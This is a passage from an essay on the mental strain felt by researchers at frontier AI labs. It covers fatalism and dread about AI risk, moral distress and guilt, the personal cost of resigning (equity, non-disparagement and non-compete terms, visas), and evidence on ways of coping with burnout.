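The fatalism that Coxon described to Time may protect people in the short run, because someone who thinks she can't change the outcome doesn't have to keep asking herself whether she should. But she may also stop looking for things she could change.

Fatalism can't be universal. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 people signed, asked a government to help make a slowdown possible, and people who believed nothing could stop the race would have little reason to sign it. Coxon may have noticed resignation most in the teams he knew, and pretraining researchers would have more reason to feel it because their work drives the race most directly.

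Five days after he resigned, he also told the BBC that the remaining staff were "genuinely frightened", as The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reported. In his original statement, he said that executives and senior researchers who spoke carefully to the press had privately told him they were afraid. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed that such beliefs exist, but believing that AI might kill everyone doesn't show how much a person suffers from it, since most people know they will die and still enjoy daily life.

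Dread about AI affects some people's practical decisions. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he had stopped putting money into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. If he is wrong, he will have less money in old age. Bengio wrote that he found the thought of leaving his grandchildren's future to chance "unbearable", and changed his research because of it. In Greenberg's survey, 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression and 22% a fear of death.

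Red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave before criminals do, have a more immediate source of distress. They may spend the day pretending to be someone who wants to build a bomb, abuse a child or talk a stranger into suicide, and imagining what would happen if the model helped. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that the task never really ends and can demoralise people who feel they prevent only a tiny share of the possible harm.

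### Guilt and moral distress

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. It arises when someone believes she knows the right action but her institution makes it almost impossible to take. Jameton had noticed that nurses who brought him ethical problems often felt sure about what was right. A nurse might be convinced that a dying patient should have no more painful treatment, but the doctors had ordered it and the hospital expected her to give it. Jameton distinguished this from a moral dilemma, in which a person can't tell which of two actions is right.

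The idea of moral distress can apply to researchers at frontier labs even though they could resign. Many nurses could resign too, and Mary Corley and colleagues (2001) found that 15% of the 214 they surveyed had at some time left a post because of moral distress. Resigning also doesn't always make the right action possible. If a safety researcher believes that her lab should delay a model for three months, she can't delay it by staying or by leaving. Her situation is much like that of a nurse who objects to a treatment her patient would still get if she quit.

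The idea fits less well if she thinks the right action is to stop doing her own work. She can do that tomorrow, though with some sacrifice, so if she stays she is more likely to feel guilt than moral distress in Jameton's sense. It also fits badly if she doesn't know what is right, and the earlier model of one hire suggests that few people at a lab can know whether they raise or lower the risk. Some bioethicists, including Stephen Campbell, Connie Ulrich and Christine Grady (2016), want to widen the term to cover distress from this kind of uncertainty. Their definition would include many more AI researchers but be less precise.

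The closest evidence from the AI industry comes from interviews about fairness and bias. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described "ethical fatigue", exhaustion from arguing for fairness in organisations that rewarded speed. One said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery". Women and members of racial minorities described additional strain when their teams expected them to speak for everyone who wasn't represented. Jameton's nurses felt much the same distress. Nahar and colleagues also cite a good deal of earlier research in which managers pushed back against staff who raised such concerns. But these interviews can't show how common the feeling is, or whether people who worry about extinction feel it more strongly.

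Coxon asked lab researchers to consider in advance whether they would want to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind." A person who raises objections for months and then helps to start the run anyway may remember it for a long time. Bengio wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to earlier warnings.

### Working towards one's own replacement

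Researchers at frontier labs may be among the first people whose jobs can be done by the AI they build. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how Claude had changed their work, and interviewed 53 of them. Many were pleased to get more done and to try tasks outside their speciality, but one said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Others worried that their skills would fade, or missed the junior colleagues who now took their questions to Claude.

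This is rare direct evidence from inside a lab, but staff were answering their own employer's questions, and the models have improved a lot since. The later experiment in which AI agents beat experienced safety researchers on seven problems would presumably worry such people more.

Staff with large shareholdings would still have an income if they lost their jobs, but they would lose work they are good at. Those who joined to make AI safe might also lose their reason for being at the lab if an AI agent could do that work better. A sincere idealist should be glad that the work is done better, but she may also be miserable, especially if she gave up other careers to do it.

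### What zookeepers put up with

Idealism may make people accept bad conditions. Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson (2009) interviewed 23 zookeepers and then surveyed 982 at 157 zoos. Most had degrees but were badly paid for dirty work, and many had volunteered for months or years before a zoo hired them. Zookeepers who felt a stronger calling found their work more meaningful and important. They also felt a stronger moral duty to do it, and were more willing to give up pay, free time and physical comfort for the animals.

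Managers could exploit the zookeepers' sense of calling, but it also made the zookeepers harder to manage. Those who saw their work as a duty expected the zoo to share that duty, and watched suspiciously for signs that it didn't. The survey questioned zookeepers only once, so it can't establish that callings cause sacrifice. People who have already made sacrifices may decide that they must have had a calling.

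Other people also excuse such treatment. In experiments by Jay Kim, Troy Campbell, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay (2020), more than 2,400 participants read about workers and judged how their bosses treated them. Participants thought it more legitimate to make a worker do unpaid overtime, give up family time or do demeaning tasks outside the job description if they believed the worker was passionate about the job. They assumed that such a worker would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward. Participants who read about an exploited worker were also more likely to assume that he was passionate.

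A researcher with $10 million in shares isn't exploited in the ordinary sense, since labs pay extremely well for long hours and many researchers could afford to refuse them. But the money doesn't give them back their sleep or their children's early years, and "they love it" is a bad reason for a manager to ignore exhaustion at any salary. A sense of calling might also lead researchers to treat moral discomfort as a sacrifice the mission requires, when they ought to treat it as a warning. This is speculation, because nobody has tested it on lab staff.

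The findings fit people on the edges of the field better than they fit a senior engineer at OpenAI. Someone who moves from one three-month AI safety fellowship to another, hoping for a permanent job, is more like a zoo volunteer. About a fifth of one group of 647 former fellows had done another such fellowship.

### The price of leaving

Shares are the most obvious thing a researcher gives up by resigning. A company usually grants them at the start, but the employee earns them gradually, or "vests", over several years. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years, and resigns after three. She loses a quarter of them, worth $500,000 at the original price. If the shares are now worth ten times as much, she loses $5 million, so resigning in protest costs her more when the lab has done well.

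Coxon gave up all the equity he had been granted. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of it would have vested and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had stayed until November, he could have kept some of the shares. Most people would find the same choice harder after five years in the job.

Departing OpenAI staff used to risk losing even their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose his. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement also forbade staff to reveal that it existed, and that some had only a week to decide whether to sign. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to vested shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that contained the threat,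 some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms. Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said that July that it was removing them.

A former employee can now say that her old lab is reckless, but ordinary confidentiality agreements still usually keep her from describing the unreleased model or internal test that convinced her. Outsiders have to take her word for it, and the lab can say she is mistaken without showing them anything.

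California, where most frontier labs are based, voids nearly all non-compete clauses. British staff have less protection. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind barred some of its UK researchers from joining a competitor for up to a year after they left, while continuing to pay them in full. A researcher who returns after a year away will have missed several generations of models.

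Visas can make resignation much riskier. A worker on an H-1B visa generally has only 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor. If her old employer had also been sponsoring her for permanent residence, she may have to repeat part of that process. An American colleague with the same doubts and savings could resign and take a year to think about what to do next.

Researchers who leave a lab also lose access to the strongest models, the computing power and the people who understand their work, and they have few other places to go. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time jobs at organisations devoted to AI safety, slightly fewer than the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If a tenth of those signatories resigned together, they would need jobs equal to just over a tenth of the field. Employers there mostly want senior people who need little supervision, so a well-known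 researcher from a lab would probably find a job. Newcomers face much worse odds. MATS, one of the main training fellowships, has recently accepted only 4% to 7% of applicants.

### Refusing to join, and staying against friends' advice

Someone who turns down a job at a lab gives up the salary and shares from the start. Hardly anyone notices, because the refusal is a private email to a recruiter, while a public resignation can bring attention and invitations to speak.

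A researcher who refuses capabilities work may lose status too. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where people use it for a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. This is one writer's impression of one region, and attitudes there may have changed after the public alarm of September 2026. But a young researcher who wants her peers' respect has a reason to choose capabilities work, whatever she thinks of the risk. Outside the Bay Area, she may instead know nobody who takes the subject seriously.

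People who stay at a lab can lose friends as well, particularly those who came to AI through the safety community. When Soares criticises Anthropic or Bengio tells safety-minded staff to leave, they are talking partly about former colleagues or students. Greenberg found that 28% of his respondents had interpersonal difficulties and 32% felt lonely or isolated, but he didn't ask lab staff specifically whether friends disapproved of their jobs. An employee can avoid unpleasant arguments with old friends by spending time only with colleagues, but those arguments may be good for her. Without them, she would be much like Gusterson's weapons scientists, who had nobody close to them in a position to question their beliefs.

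### What helps people cope

Most of the mental health advice within the AI safety community is familiar. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, wanted a way to do good "without grinding yourself to a pulp", and the two drew on conversations with therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. makataomu's advice is to do something about your mental health "before it does something to you". For red-teamers, *When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends adapting the methods therapists use to cope when they repeatedly see the same distress and begin to doubt that their work makes a difference.

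There is some evidence that structured help works. The non-profit Rethink Wellbeing has run a 12-week programme for more than 150 effective altruists, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. The organisation says participants reported 20–30% fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety and gained the equivalent of about eight extra working hours a week. These are the provider's own figures, and people who sign up when they feel terrible often improve anyway. But cognitive behavioural therapy has a strong record in clinical trials, so some real benefit is likely. It is a little worrying that the organisation advertises extra working hours to people whose main difficulty is that they can't stop working.

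Changing the job may reduce burnout more than treating the person does. Maria Panagioti and colleagues (2017) combined 19 controlled studies of efforts to reduce burnout among doctors. Programmes for individual doctors, such as mindfulness courses, had a small effect, while changes by the organisation, such as different schedules or a lighter workload, had an effect about two and a half times as large. In the technology survey, people with effective managers were about 65% more satisfied with their jobs, but only a quarter of respondents thought their manager was highly effective. This is a correlation, and satisfied people may rate their managers more generously, but good management costs little compared with losing a senior researcher.

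A lab could limit hours, give people real holidays and rotate red-teamers out of the worst material. It could also tell staff in advance what evidence would delay a launch, so that they don't have to fight about it at the last minute. Shorter hours will be the hardest to get, because a manager who believes that a reckless rival is three months behind will be reluctant to let staff work less.
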